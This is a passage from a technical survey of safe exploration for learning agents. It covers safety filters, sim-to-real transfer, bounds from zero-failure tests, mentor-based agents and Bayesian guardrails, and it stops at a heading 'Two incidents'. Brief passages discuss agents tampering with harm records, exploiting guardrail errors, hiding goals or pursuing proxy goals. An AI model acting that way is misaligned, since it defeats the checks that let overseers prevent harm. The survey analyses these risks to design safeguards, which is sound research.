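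| What the filter uses | Overlap | Hazards accepted | Block hazards accepted | Safe actions refused | Goals reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The planner's own code | 96–97% | 1.8% | 15.3% | 30.2% | 39% |
| A world-model code also trained on safety labels | 94–96% | 2.1% | 11.6% | 31.8% | 32% |
| A separate encoder trained only on safety labels | 44–46% | 2.1% | 2.9% | 16.1% | 72% |

The planner's code left out the block. The scenes in each of 600 pairs differed only in the block's position, which made the same push safe in one scene and hazardous in the other. The filter on the planner's code made the same decision for both scenes in every pair, while the filter with the separate encoder told 86% of the pairs apart. A shortage of data can't be the whole explanation, since every training episode contained a block. The world model's encoder learns to produce codes that are easy to predict,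 and it can do this without encoding the block.

Without a filter, the planner also reached 72% of its goals, but 48% of episodes ended in a collision. The filter with the separate encoder reduced collisions to 7% of episodes. The filter on the planner's code reduced them to 4%, but it left the ball stuck in 61% of the episodes where the goal was reachable.

### How an average hides one kind of hazard

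All three filters came close to the 2% limit, yet the first accepted 15.3% of the hazards that the block caused. The limit applies to the average over all hazards, and most of them involved walls. If block hazards made up 10% of the total, they would add about 1.5 percentage points to the average. Accepting 0.3% of the wall hazards would add about 0.3 points, for a total of 1.8%. The filter could accept every hazard of a kind that made up 2% of the total without exceeding the limit.

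Calibrating separately on block hazards would lower their rate to 2% and take at least 49 recorded examples. A filter with no information about the block could meet this limit only by refusing many more safe actions. Someone would also have to know that block hazards needed separate calibration, which is impossible for a kind of accident nobody has thought of.

The results come from one maze and one world model, and the calibration used random actions. A planner chooses its actions deliberately, so it may face a different mix of hazards. Mootz and colleagues leave extending the guarantee to planned actions for future work.

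## Moving the trials into a simulator and what a clean test record shows

A robot can learn to predict spills only from recordings that include them, so someone has to cause spills to collect the data. The most common way to avoid the damage is to train the policy in a simulator, where it can make dangerous mistakes safely, and then run it on the real machine.

A simulator is a dynamics model, since it takes a state and an action and returns the next state. Moving the trials into it makes safety depend on its accuracy. Suppose a simulated cart brakes at 5 m/s² and earns more reward for reaching the wall sooner. After enough simulated crashes, it learns to hold 10 m/s until it is 10 m from the wall and then brake fully. A real cart that brakes at 4 m/s² hits the wall at about 4.5 m/s on its first approach. Training makes such crashes more likely, because any safety margin reduces reward in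 the simulator, so the policy learns to leave none.

### Randomizing the simulator

Domain randomization trains one policy in many simulators with different physical properties. If the cart's braking varies from 4 to 6 m/s² between simulators, a policy that crashes in none of them must allow for the weakest brakes. *SPiDR* (As, Qu and colleagues, 2025) calls domain randomization the standard tool for moving policies from simulation to reality, but warns that it often fails to meet safety constraints in practice.

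One reason is that a policy can meet a limit on the average crash rate while still crashing the few simulated carts with bad brakes, just as it can while crashing in a few episodes on a wet floor. If the real cart has bad brakes, it may crash every time.

The simulators may also all be wrong. As and colleagues prove that

C_real ≤ C_sim + γL/(1 − γ) · D,

where C_real is the expected discounted cost in reality and C_sim is its average over the simulators. L limits how fast the expected future cost changes from one real state to another. D is the average distance between the simulators' predicted next states and the real ones, over the states and actions that the policy visits in simulation. With γ = 0.99, L = 1 and D = 0.01, the last term is 0.99. To guarantee a real cost of at most 1, the policy would have to keep its simulated cost to 0.01.

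D covers only the situations the policy visits, so a policy can reduce D by avoiding those where the simulators are inaccurate. Calculating D requires real measurements, so SPiDR estimates the inaccuracy from how much several randomized simulators disagree. It gives them the same state and action, measures the variance v of their predictions, and trains the policy on the cost c + λv. For a four-legged robot, v rose sharply around the times the robot stumbled or flipped over. On two kinds of real robot, policies trained this way met their safety limits without any earlier real trials.

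The proof requires λv to be at least as large as the error term it replaces. As with an ensemble of neural networks, disagreement among the simulators can't reveal an error they all share, such as leaving out the edge of the loading dock. The penalty can also keep the robot out of places that are safe in reality but uncertain in simulation.

### From simulation to laboratory to field

Engineers usually try a self-driving car on a test track before allowing it on public roads. *Sim-to-Lab-to-Real* (Hsu, Ren and colleagues, 2022) turns this practice into a training method for robots that navigate by camera.

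In the first stage, Sim, the robot may crash freely. It learns a task policy and a backup policy in up to 500 simulated rooms with randomly arranged furniture. It also learns to predict how close it will come to an obstacle if it takes a proposed action and then follows the backup policy. In the second stage, Lab, it adapts to more specific rooms, and the backup policy takes over whenever the predicted clearance is too small. In the last stage, Real, the robot is deployed in rooms it has never seen.

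The clearance signal is more informative than Recovery RL's yes-or-no accident labels because the robot can also learn from near misses. Hsu and colleagues report that their method led to 4% to 77% fewer violations during Lab training than methods that use risk critics, depending on the setting. In the most realistic rooms, the reduction was 23%. The furniture there left little space for a robot 50 cm across, and the backup policy sometimes steered the robot into places it couldn't leave.

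The method also gives a guarantee about new rooms. It trains a family of policies, and a random code picks one for each run. With probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of N Lab rooms,

true success ≥ measured success − √[(KL + ln(2√N/δ)) / (2N)].

Success means completing the task without a collision. KL measures how much Lab training changed the mix of policies that came out of Sim. With KL = 10 and δ = 0.01, the amount subtracted is about 0.30 for 100 rooms and 0.10 for 1,000. Hsu and colleagues use a slightly tighter version, and their guaranteed lower bounds are between 70% and 90%, so even the highest allows one run in ten to fail.

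The formula works without a description of the rooms, but only if the real rooms come from the same distribution as the Lab rooms. In these experiments the Lab was a simulator, because the method needs at least a few hundred rooms. The guarantee doesn't cover a glass table that the Lab software can't draw. Hsu and colleagues then tested a four-legged robot three times in each of ten real indoor spaces. It was safer and more successful than the robots trained by the comparison methods.

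### Agents trained in many worlds

A more ambitious approach is to train one agent in so many worlds that it can cope with a new one. *SIMA 2* (SIMA Team, Google DeepMind, 2025) describes such an agent, built on a Gemini language model. The agent sees only the screen and acts through a keyboard and mouse. After training in three research environments and seven commercial games, it completed tasks from 26 of 50 categories in *Minecraft*, which it had never played, compared with two for its predecessor. People new to *Minecraft* succeeded in about 19% of first attempts on a sample of these tasks, though the researchers caution against a direct comparison. People tended to fail because they ran out of time, and the agent because it explored badly.

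The agent could also train itself in an unfamiliar world. One Gemini model proposed tasks and another scored the recorded attempts from 0 to 100, with 50 counting as success. In the Viking survival game *ASKA*, the agent at first succeeded at less than a quarter of a fixed set of tasks, and eventually at all of them. It then practised in city scenes generated by Genie 3, a world model that produces interactive scenes from a description. This improved its scores on most test tasks in natural scenes, such as walking to a red mushroom.

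These results measure whether the agent completed its tasks in a game, where breaking things does no harm, but not what it would have broken along the way in a real setting.

Generated worlds are improving quickly. Hadsell, Rivas and Qi's *Genie 4* announced a successor to Genie 3 in October 2026, with sound and better physics. The new model keeps a scene consistent for up to two minutes, twice as long as Genie 3, according to The Indian Express' *What is Genie 4, Google’s new world model*. The Free Press Journal's *Google DeepMind Unveils Genie 4 For Real-Time AI Worlds With Built-In Audio* describes an experiment in which a Gemini model broke robot tasks into steps and Genie 4 simulated them, so that robots could rehearse before acting. But news.at's *Genie 4* reports that DeepMind lists complex physics and spatial accuracy among the model's remaining weaknesses. Both matter for safety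 and are hard to judge by eye. For example, a video of a cart braking at 5 m/s² looks much like one of a cart braking at 4 m/s².

### Exploration by the algorithm and by the policy

Training in a simulator involves two kinds of exploration. The training algorithm explores across episodes, for instance with the ε-greedy rule, while the trained policy explores within an episode by gathering information that will help it later in that episode. If the cart's brakes differ from one episode to the next, a good policy learns to tap them early to find out how strong they are. Similarly, OpenAI Five, a program that played the video game *Dota 2*, learned to check the health of a powerful monster after its developers randomized that health during training.

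Designers have to add exploration across episodes deliberately, and it often lowers reward in the current episode. Exploration within an episode tends to emerge during training without being designed, because it raises that episode's reward. It is also harder to separate from the rest of the agent's behavior. An engineer can switch off the ε-greedy rule, but a cart that taps its brakes to test them does so with the same policy it uses to drive.

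An agent that trains in simulation and keeps adapting after release continues to explore, now in one long episode that nobody resets. Suppose the cart has learned to test its brakes by stopping from 6 m/s when it is 5 m from the wall. With simulated braking of 4 m/s² or more, it needs at most 4.5 m to stop. If the real brakes deliver only 3 m/s², it needs 6 m, and the test causes a crash. Limiting random actions during training can't prevent this, because the action isn't random and training is over. Guerrier and colleagues conclude from the gap between simulation and reality that safety measures have to operate during both training and deployment. However, a filter running during deployment would still approve the test if it assumed braking of at least 4 m/s².

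Alignment researchers disagree about how much the distinction matters. Some expect it to fade because people learn continuously, without episodes, and future agents may do the same. Others reply that it will still matter whether training rewarded a piece of exploration or an outside rule added it. They also disagree about which kind is safer. Random exploration can be safe on average if the surroundings tolerate random actions, and engineers can check whether they do. Others object that safe exploration usually means making no serious mistakes, and one random action can lead into a trap.

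The policy may also explore for the wrong thing. Suppose an agent learns to reach a maze exit that is always marked with a green arrow. In a larger maze, where the arrow and the exit are in different places, the agent may search efficiently for the arrow and never check whether its designers wanted the exit. An agent uncertain about its goal would have a reason to check, but nobody has a reliable way to give it the right uncertainty.

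### Testing a claim of safety

Someone who has to judge a claim that an agent learns safely can proceed as follows:

1. Count every violation from the first real action, including those during data collection and tuning. Report the total as well as the average, and list severe accidents separately.
2. Change the dynamics beyond the range used in training. If the cart trained with braking between 4 and 6 m/s², test it at 3.5, 3 and 2.5, then add a delay to its sensors. The aim is to find where it starts to fail and how much warning it gives.
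3. Add a hazard that appears in neither the training data nor the safety rule. Someone outside the development team should choose it, and a separate sensor should record the harm, since the agent's own cost signal may miss it.
4. If the agent will keep learning after release, leave learning switched on and repeat the changes partway through a run.
5. Freeze the design, including any learning rule, and run it repeatedly under the conditions in which people will use it.

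The first four steps should take place in a simulator or behind a physical barrier wherever an accident would matter. These steps are meant to find failures, and even one failure is informative. The last step is to estimate how often failures happen, which takes far more trials than people tend to expect.

### What zero failures prove

Suppose each trial fails with probability p, independently of the others. The chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which this chance falls to 5%:

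(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n.

| Trials without a failure | Upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 30 | about 10% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 3,000,000 | 1 in a million |

(A two-sided interval, like the earlier one for skids, gives about 3.7/n.) Even if all 30 runs of the four-legged robot had been collision-free, they would have ruled out only failure rates above about 10%.

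Showing that a cart crashes less than once in a million trips takes about three million clean trips. At a minute each, that is 5.7 years of continuous driving for one cart, or three weeks for a hundred. If one trip ends in a crash, the upper bound on the crash rate after n trips rises to about 4.7/n, so the operator needs 4.7 million trips. If the developers respond by changing the software, they must restart the count unless they can show that the change is harmless. A fleet that makes a million trips a day could meet this standard and still crash about once a day.

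Trials are often not independent. Suppose a hundred carts make 30,000 trips each, each in its own warehouse, and crashes depend mainly on the floor. The effective sample size is then closer to 100 than to three million, so about 3% of all warehouses could still be dangerous. The formula also assumes that somebody notices every failure. If inspectors notice only half, the bound doubles to 6/n.

Simulated trials are cheap enough to reach these numbers, but they bound the failure rate in the simulator. Let Δ be the largest difference between the probabilities that the simulator and reality give to any event in an episode. Then

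p_real ≤ p_sim + Δ.

Three billion clean simulated trips bring the bound on p_sim down to one in a billion. If Δ could be as large as one in a thousand, the bound on p_real is still about one in a thousand, and only real measurements can reduce Δ.

The Decoder's *Waymo taps Google Deepmind's Genie 3 to simulate driving scenarios* reports that the robotaxi company's cars had driven nearly 200 million miles without a driver, and billions more in simulation. Even if each real mile were an independent trial of unchanged software, a kind of accident that had never happened could still occur as often as once in about 67 million miles. Waymo also uses a version of Genie 3 to simulate events that its cars have never encountered, such as an elephant on the road or a tornado. This is a good way to look for failures, but Waymo published no benchmark results with the announcement, and a clean run in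 these simulations shows little about how the cars would handle the real events.

### What the benchmarks measure

Safety Gym and its successor Safety Gymnasium are collections of simulated tasks in which robots pursue goals while avoiding hazards. They let researchers compare algorithms on the same tasks. Safety Gym's cost rate covers the first step of the procedure above, and researchers can also use such tasks for the second step. For example, As and colleagues evaluated SPiDR on Safety Gym and other simulated benchmarks by transferring policies from one simulator to another with different dynamics.

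A good score is weaker evidence about the other steps. The benchmark supplies the cost signal, so a harm that the signal leaves out can't lower the score. Every episode ends in a reset, so a crash has no lasting consequences. If each step in contact with a hazard adds 1 to the episode's cost, a robot can spend 25 steps of every episode in contact and still meet the common cost limit of 25.

A clean training run on a benchmark also does not establish a low failure rate. A run of ten million steps, with 1,000 steps per episode, contains 10,000 episodes, but the policy changes throughout, so they are not repeated trials of one policy. Even if they were, 10,000 clean episodes would still be consistent with a failure rate of one in every 3,300 episodes.

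## Exploring without a model by asking for help

A simulator contains only what its makers thought to include, and a clean test record covers only conditions similar to those tested. An agent in an unfamiliar world may have no simulator, test record, dynamics model, list of hazards or backup policy. It can still explore by trying everything or by asking someone for help.

### Why a thorough explorer destroys itself

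*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* considers an agent that could be in any computable environment, meaning one whose probabilities a program can calculate. The environment need not be an MDP, and nobody resets it. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the value of a policy is the expected weighted average of future rewards.

An agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if, in every such environment, the gap between its value and the best value available from its current position shrinks to zero with probability 1. The weak version requires only that the average gap over time shrink to zero. Past mistakes don't count against the agent under either standard, so both look easy to meet. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2019) had already introduced Inq, an agent that meets the strong standard and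 explores more often when it expects to learn more.

The later paper, by the same three researchers, proves that for a strongly asymptotically optimal agent, every event eventually either happens or becomes inaccessible. An event is accessible if some recognizable situation keeps recurring from which following a fixed policy for a fixed number of steps would cause the event with at least some fixed probability ε. If the event is the agent's own destruction, then the agent either is destroyed or reaches a point after which it never again has a recognizable opportunity to destroy itself. The researchers call an agent in the second case incapacitated, and a cart that no policy could drive off the loading dock, for example, probably can't drive to many other places either.

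The proof compares the real environment with an imaginary one. Suppose the agent presses a red button seven times, gains nothing, and never presses it again. The imaginary environment is identical to the real one, except that the eighth press brings the maximum reward for ever. A computer could simulate this environment, so the agent has to become optimal there too. But the two environments differ only after the eighth press, so the agent behaves the same way in both and never makes that press. In the imaginary environment, it forgoes a value of 1 for ever, which contradicts its optimality.

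The same argument applies to any number of presses, and to any sequence of actions in any situation that keeps recurring. The agent must therefore try every sequence infinitely often, including the destructive ones. If a sequence destroys the agent with probability at least ε each time, the agent's chance of surviving N attempts is at most (1 − ε)^N, which goes to zero as N grows.

The theorem assumes that the agent's value never approaches 1 in the real environment. An agent that received nearly the maximum reward forever would have nothing to gain from the button. A designer could try to avoid the theorem's conclusion by arranging such rewards, but the researchers point out that this would basically freeze the agent's policy. Inq and the other known asymptotically optimal agents try everything even without the assumption.

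A cautious designer would instead drop the requirement that the agent become optimal in every computable environment, because it forces the agent to take the miraculous eighth press seriously, however unlikely it is. One of the researchers recalls wondering as a child whether people could fly if they jumped from high enough. He sensibly left the question open because he could never settle it safely.

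An agent that weighs possibilities by their probability can also stop exploring. Suppose one action always gives a reward of 0.5. Another gives 0 until some unknown time and 1 from then on, but there is a 50% chance that this time never comes. With a discount factor of 0.9, trying the second action once at the start raises the expected value from 0.5 to 0.5875. After a failed attempt at step 100, the probability that the action will never give a reward is about 99%. Another attempt then has an expected value of at most 0.455, below the 0.5 from the first action, so the agent stops trying. It may miss the higher reward as a result, so it is no longer asymptotically optimal.

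### Leaving the exploration to a mentor

How well the Bayesian agent avoids danger depends on its initial beliefs. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat* therefore proposes another agent, Mentee, which leaves exploration to a mentor. At each step, Mentee calculates how much it expects to learn about the environment and the mentor's policy if the mentor acts for a while. The more it expects to learn, the more likely it is to let the mentor act. When it acts itself, it takes the action with the highest expected reward under its current beliefs.

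Mentee starts with finite uncertainty, so it has a finite amount to learn, and its probability of handing control to the mentor falls to zero. The researchers also prove that Mentee's value eventually at least matches the mentor's. They tested an approximate version in a 10-by-10 grid where each cell had a 20% chance of containing a trap that took away 30 points at every step from then on. The mentor knew where the traps were and avoided them, but otherwise moved at random. Over 20 runs, Mentee handed over control on about 6.7% of steps and earned more than its mentor, while Inq and two other thorough explorers kept exploring until they fell into traps.

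A mentor who demonstrates has an easier job than a supervisor who blocks dangerous actions, because the supervisor has to recognize when a complicated, unfamiliar sequence of actions is dangerous. The mentor only has to avoid carrying out such a sequence, and may do so just by never thinking of it.

But Mentee's safety guarantee covers only exploration. The agent can still enter a trap while pursuing reward if its beliefs about unfamiliar situations are wrong. To be safe overall, an agent has to ask for help whenever it is about to rely on a belief about an unfamiliar situation.

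### Multiplying the chances of survival

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, study when an agent can do this without asking for ever. They score each step by the probability μ_t that it causes no catastrophe, given that none has happened yet. The chance of surviving T steps is the product

μ₁ · μ₂ · … · μ_T.

The agent's regret is the mentor's product minus its own. The aim is for both this whole gap and the share of steps on which the agent asks for help to shrink to zero as the planned number of steps grows. In ordinary learning theory, only the average loss per step has to shrink, so a learner that makes 1,000 serious mistakes in a million steps would be acceptable.

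The agent never observes μ_t, since an accident-free step doesn't reveal how likely an accident was. It learns only from the mentor's actions.

The first result is that an agent that asks for help on a shrinking share of steps is almost certain to cause a catastrophe in the worst case, even if the mentor is perfectly safe, unless the mentor's behaviour has some learnable structure. The proof divides the possible situations into many small sections. In each section, one of two actions is safe and the other carries a small risk, and knowing which is safe in one section doesn't help the agent predict which is safe in another.

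Suppose there are 10,000 sections and the agent asks 1,000 questions in a million steps. At least 9,000 sections never get a question, and the agent can only guess there. About half its guesses are wrong, so it makes at least 450,000 mistakes. If the chance that a wrong action causes a catastrophe is 1 in 20,000 in the middle of a section and falls to zero at the edges, the average mistake has a 1 in 40,000 chance of causing one. That risk is small, but with so many mistakes the agent's chance of surviving is at most about 1 in 77,000.

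The positive result requires the mentor's policy to belong to a known class that isn't too flexible. One measure of flexibility is the VC dimension, the size of the largest set of situations to which policies in the class can assign two actions in every possible way. For example, the class of policies of the form "brake if the wall is nearer than some distance, otherwise drive on" has a VC dimension of 1, because no such policy brakes at 20 m and drives on at 10 m. In the negative example, every section can have its own answer, so the VC dimension grows with the number of sections.

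If the VC dimension is finite and situations don't cluster too tightly, both the regret and the share of steps on which the agent asks for help go to zero. The clustering condition is unnecessary if the Littlestone dimension, a stricter measure, is finite. The researchers conclude that an agent that can ask for help can learn whatever is learnable when mistakes are harmless, even if mistakes are catastrophic.

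### Asking only in unfamiliar states

An agent that avoids every catastrophe may still achieve nothing. In 2025, Plaut and colleagues proved that an agent can also earn high reward in a world with traps and no resets, while asking for help less and less often. The 2024 paper had left this question open.

Their agent combines an ordinary learning algorithm, the default, with a test of familiarity. At each step:

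1. The default algorithm proposes an action for the current state.
2. The agent looks through the unfamiliar states where it asked for help earlier and the mentor chose that same action. It finds the one closest to the current state.
3. If the distance is greater than a threshold ε, the agent asks, and carries out the mentor's action.
4. Otherwise, it carries out the proposed action.

The agent also asks for help at random on a small share of steps, to train the default algorithm. It looks only at states where the mentor chose the action it is considering, because nearby states where the mentor braked give it no reason to think that accelerating is safe.

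The test works because of an assumption called local generalization. Taking the action that the mentor chose in state s′, when the agent is actually in state s, may lower the chance of avoiding catastrophe by at most

L · ‖s − s′‖,

where ‖s − s′‖ is the distance between the states and L is a constant. The agent doesn't need to know L. For T steps and n state variables, the researchers set ε to T^(−1/(n+1)).

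The proof has three stages, called reductions. Each turns an algorithm for one problem into an algorithm for a harder one.

The first starts with a learner that sees the mentor's action after every step, and has it ask on only k of the T steps on average, chosen at random. The limit on its expected number of mistakes then grows by a factor of T/k. For the cart, which has two state variables, distance and speed, the theorem sets k to 100,000 over a million steps. A learner that would have made one mistake when it saw every answer now makes at most ten on average.

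The second reduction adds the familiarity test. The cart can still make those ten mistakes, but only in states within ε = 0.01 of one where the mentor took the same action. With L = 1, each mistake adds at most 0.01 to the chance of a catastrophe, and all ten add at most 0.1. A learner that started with ten mistakes instead of one would make up to 100, and the limit would rise to 1, which any probability satisfies.

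The third reduction keeps the same algorithm and shows that avoiding catastrophe, defined here as any departure from where the mentor's actions would have led, also secures reward. If the agent probably never departs far from the mentor's course, it probably visits states about as good as the mentor's, and if it does depart, it can lose at most one unit of reward per step. The shortfall in reward is therefore at most T + 1 times the limit from the second reduction, or about 100,000 out of a possible million for the cart.

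Unlike asymptotic optimality, this measure penalizes an agent for entering a trap. The mentor and the agent start from the same state and each follow their own path, so if the mentor reaches Heaven and the agent reaches Hell, the agent's regret includes all the reward it misses afterwards.

### What each extra variable costs

The final theorem limits both the regret and the number of questions to about

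T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)),

leaving out constants and a logarithmic factor. The exponent is less than 1, so both grow more slowly than time. With many variables, it is only just less than 1. Over a million steps:

| State variables (n) | Threshold ε | T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)) | As a share of all steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 32,000 | 3% |
| 2 | 0.01 | 100,000 | 10% |
| 10 | 0.28 | 530,000 | 53% |
| 544 | 0.98 | 990,000 | 99% |

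The last row corresponds to the compressed camera codes in the simplest experiment with latent safety filters. The share falls very slowly over time. With ten variables, it reaches 10% only after 10²² steps, or about 300 trillion years at one step per second.

The cause is the same exponential growth that limits the grids in Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, because each extra variable multiplies the number of examples needed to cover the space. The theorem avoids this by loosening the threshold as n grows, but then the agent relies on less similar examples, so its mistakes can be worse. Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that their bounds are barely better than linear for large n, and suggest starting with a set of recorded examples so that the mentor doesn't have to cover the whole space.

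### What the mentor and the distance have to provide

The theorem bounds the agent's risk of catastrophe relative to its mentor's. If the mentor would cause a catastrophe in 5% of runs, the agent could cause one in slightly more than 5% and still satisfy the guarantee. Plaut, Zhu and Russell think that a high-stakes application needs a mentor who is almost always safe, and that without one it may be better to avoid the application.

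The mentor also has to answer in time. In the theorem, the mentor's action takes effect in the same step as the agent's request. Suppose the cart is 13 m from the wall, moving at 10 m/s, and can brake at 5 m/s², so it needs 10 m to stop. If it coasts for one second while a person decides, it has 3 m left to brake and hits the wall at about 8.4 m/s. A coding tool that asks for approval can usually wait, but a moving cart has to ask while waiting is still safe, so it still needs to know something about its dynamics.

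The hardest requirement to meet is a measure of distance between states that reflects danger. Suppose the mentor accelerated when the cart had an empty tray and was 20 m from the wall, moving at 5 m/s. Later the cart is at the same distance from the wall and moving at the same speed, but it carries a tall stack of crates that will topple if the cart accelerates. If the state leaves out the load, the measured distance between the two situations is zero, and the agent won't ask for help.

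Including the right variables may not be enough. Plaut and colleagues give the example of spots on an X-ray, where sizes of 3 mm and 3.1 mm usually carry similar risks. If the risk jumped at 3 mm, an encoding that simply recorded the size would put a safe case next to a dangerous one. A better encoding would place them far apart, but its designer would already have to know about the jump.

The algorithm needs only the distance to the nearest relevant example, not the encoding itself. Plaut and colleagues compare this to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar situations, which they describe as a major open problem. They also assume that the agent sees the whole state and knows the class of policies that contains the mentor's, and they say the algorithm isn't ready for practical use.

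### A safe mentor who isn't skilled

*Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) does not assume a distance between states and lets the agent become much better than its mentor. The mentor must never take an action that leads into a trap, and in every state must take the best long-term action with a probability above some fixed minimum. A mentor who picks at random among safe actions can qualify, although copying such a mentor would earn little reward.

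The agent starts with a finite list of hypotheses, each describing both the dynamics and how the mentor behaves under them. It picks a hypothesis at random, weighted by its current probability, and follows the best policy for it for a fixed number of steps. The agent removes hypotheses from the list when their probability falls too low. Before each action, it checks whether any remaining hypothesis implies that the mentor would never take that action in the current situation. If one does, the agent lets the mentor act instead, because the action might lead into a trap.

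Asking a mentor for help solves the Heaven or Hell problem with one question. The mentor never enters traps, so if it goes left, the agent can rule out every hypothesis in which left leads to Hell, even before seeing where left leads.

Let H be the effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ) for discount factor γ. In Kosoy's analysis, regret grows as H^(3/4) and the number of questions as H^(1/4). Ignoring other factors, a horizon of a million steps gives a regret of about 32,000 units of reward and about 32 questions.

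Those other factors are large, however. With N hypotheses, the worst-case regret bound also contains a factor of N^(3/2). For 100 hypotheses this factor is 1,000, and the bound is no better than the trivial one until the horizon exceeds about 10¹² steps. The sets of states and hypotheses must also be finite, and one hypothesis must be exactly right. Kosoy's agent avoids the problem of high dimension because its designer has already narrowed the possible environments to a short list.

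### Doing nothing instead of asking

A mentor may be unavailable or too expensive. Liaw and Plaut (2025), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, replace the mentor with the option to do nothing. At each step, the agent sees a new situation and either abstains, which always earns 0, or follows an existing policy that works in familiar situations. Following the policy earns at most 1 but can lose any amount. The reward changes by at most L per unit of distance between situations, so the possible loss grows with distance from familiar ones.

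Liaw and Plaut prove that caution is necessary, because an agent that always follows the policy on its first step can have infinite expected regret if very unfamiliar situations are common enough. They also prove that caution can fail when every situation is very unfamiliar, because the agent can't find out whether the policy works without risking a catastrophe, and it learns nothing by abstaining.

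Between these extremes, the algorithm draws a trusted region around the familiar situations, with a radius of ln T, or about 14 for a million steps. The agent always abstains outside this region. It divides the region into small cells and follows the policy in each one until the results show that the policy does harm there. The agent therefore learns from losses that are bad but limited.

For situations drawn independently from a fixed distribution, regret grows more slowly than T. The main term is

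T^((n+1)/(n+2)) · (ln T)^(n+1).

Even with one variable, and ignoring constants, this becomes smaller than T only after about 25 million steps. Until then, the theorem guarantees no more than an agent could achieve by always doing nothing. The algorithm also assumes that doing nothing is safe, which is true for a cart only if it is parked.

### Blocking an action on the worst plausible theory

When an agent can neither ask for help nor test an action, it can still consider what might be true. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) compares this to consulting a committee of wise people, one of whom has the correct theory of the world, though nobody knows which one. The paper's method gives a veto only to members whose theories remain plausible given the data. A majority vote could approve a disaster if most members are wrong, and giving every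 member a veto would let even a far-fetched theory block an action.

Suppose the cart comes to a dark strip on the floor, and the evidence leaves four theories:

| What the strip is | Probability | Chance of an accident |
|---|---|---|
| Paint | 60% | 0.1% |
| Water | 30% | 1% |
| Oil | 8% | 40% |
| An open pit | 2% | 90% |

The average chance of an accident, weighted by probability, is 5.4%. A guardrail that allows up to 10% and uses this average would let the cart cross.

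The cautious guardrail ranks the theories by probability. It keeps a theory if its probability is at least a fraction α of the combined probability of that theory and all those ranked above it. With α at 0.05, it keeps paint, water and oil but drops the pit, whose 2% probability is less than 5% of the total. It then uses the most pessimistic remaining theory, which is oil. Oil gives a 40% chance of an accident, so the guardrail blocks the action.

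The guarantee depends on how small α is. The researchers prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the true theory's probability never falls below δ times its initial value as data arrive. If α is less than that bound, then with the same probability the true theory always stays on the list, and the guardrail never underestimates the harm. This holds even if the agent's changing behaviour affects the data.

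In the example, α = 0.05 is too large for a 95% guarantee. If the true theory started with a 2% probability, α would have to be below 0.001, which would put the pit back on the list. With a million theories that start out equally likely, α would have to be below 1 in 20 million, so almost any far-fetched theory could block an action.

The same trade-off appeared in an experiment where a simulated agent chose among ten actions with unknown average rewards. Any reward above a threshold caused an explosion that ended the episode, and there were 1,024 possible reward rules. With a small α, the guardrail rejected almost every action, so the agent rarely died but got little reward. With α close to 1, it rejected few actions and the agent often died. In between, it did about as well as the guardrail that used the average, with sometimes more deaths and sometimes fewer. The theorem provides protection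 that the average doesn't, but no setting was clearly better in the experiment.

As with probabilistic shields, the permitted risks add up. If each action may carry a 10% risk of death, an agent could have a 93% chance of dying within an episode's 25 steps.

To use the method outside a toy problem, a designer must treat harm as an event that the theories can predict. A designer who doesn't write a rule for harm must supply data that show what counts as harm. Relying on records creates a difficulty, because "harm occurred" and "someone recorded harm" fit the same data as long as the records are accurate. With a small enough α, the guardrail keeps both theories. If tampering with the records counts as harm under the first theory, the guardrail can also block the first attempt to tamper.

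The true theory must also be among the candidates with a probability above zero. If the strip is a glass panel and no theory includes glass, the guarantee doesn't apply. The method also requires calculating the probabilities and finding the most pessimistic plausible theory before every action. This is easy with 1,024 theories, but Bengio and colleagues list both calculations as open problems for realistic theories. They suggest training neural networks to approximate the calculations, and note that an agent might then learn to exploit the networks' errors.

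In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) propose training a network to estimate the probability that a statement is true, given all the data, without ever rewarding it for the effects of its answers. The network then serves as a guardrail that compares the probability of harm if the system acts with the probability if it abstains, and blocks the action if the difference is too large. People still have to define the harmful events.

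Their safety proof addresses a different danger from the one the 2024 bound covers. The proof is meant to show that training is unlikely to produce a network that systematically understates harm, as a network with hidden goals might. It defines safety relative to what the data support rather than the truth, and it excludes harm from honest mistakes caused by too little data. An exploring agent has too little data by definition, so the proof leaves the original problem of safe exploration open.

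## Software agents in open-ended environments

A language-model agent runs commands, edits files and sends requests to other companies' services, choosing each step based on a written task and the results so far. It is the closest existing case to an explorer in an open-ended world because it keeps taking actions whose effects it can't fully know in advance. It does this during training and also after release, since it explores within an episode. Developers already use other language models as guardrails for these agents.

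### What the earlier inputs look like on a computer

The cart's state was two numbers, but a software agent's environment includes every file and running program on its own machine, plus databases and accounts on machines that belong to others. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) note in *Planarian* that the agent can observe and change this remote state only through the provider's interface. A complete record of the agent's own computer would therefore omit much of what its actions affect.

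The smoothness assumption also fails. A cart that brakes from 10.1 m/s behaves almost like one that brakes from 10 m/s, but when two deletion commands differ by one character, one may remove a test database and the other a company's only customer records. A Lipschitz constant large enough to allow for this would make one observation useless for predicting the next. The same command can also have different consequences on different days. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) reports that in tests of Git, a program that records versions of files, the documented way to undo a saved change didn't fully restore the earlier state if a merge was pending.

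Nobody has a complete list of the harms that an agent able to run any program could cause, and many actions can't be undone. Waghmare and Sufi set three conditions for restoring an earlier state exactly. Someone must have recorded that state in full, the agent or its user must have the authority to write it back without anyone else's help, and no outsider may have seen or acted on the changed state. They rated 536 tools that agents use on a scale from R0, for tools that only read, to R4, which includes tools that send content to outsiders. Of the 203 tools above R0, 115 are rated R4. These ratings are drafts, and even experts may disagree about them. When one of the researchers reviewed 148 ratings with AI assistance, 75 stayed the same and 67 went up.

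Software does have two advantages over the cart. Copying files is cheap, and an agent can usually stop between actions without causing any damage.

### Two incidents

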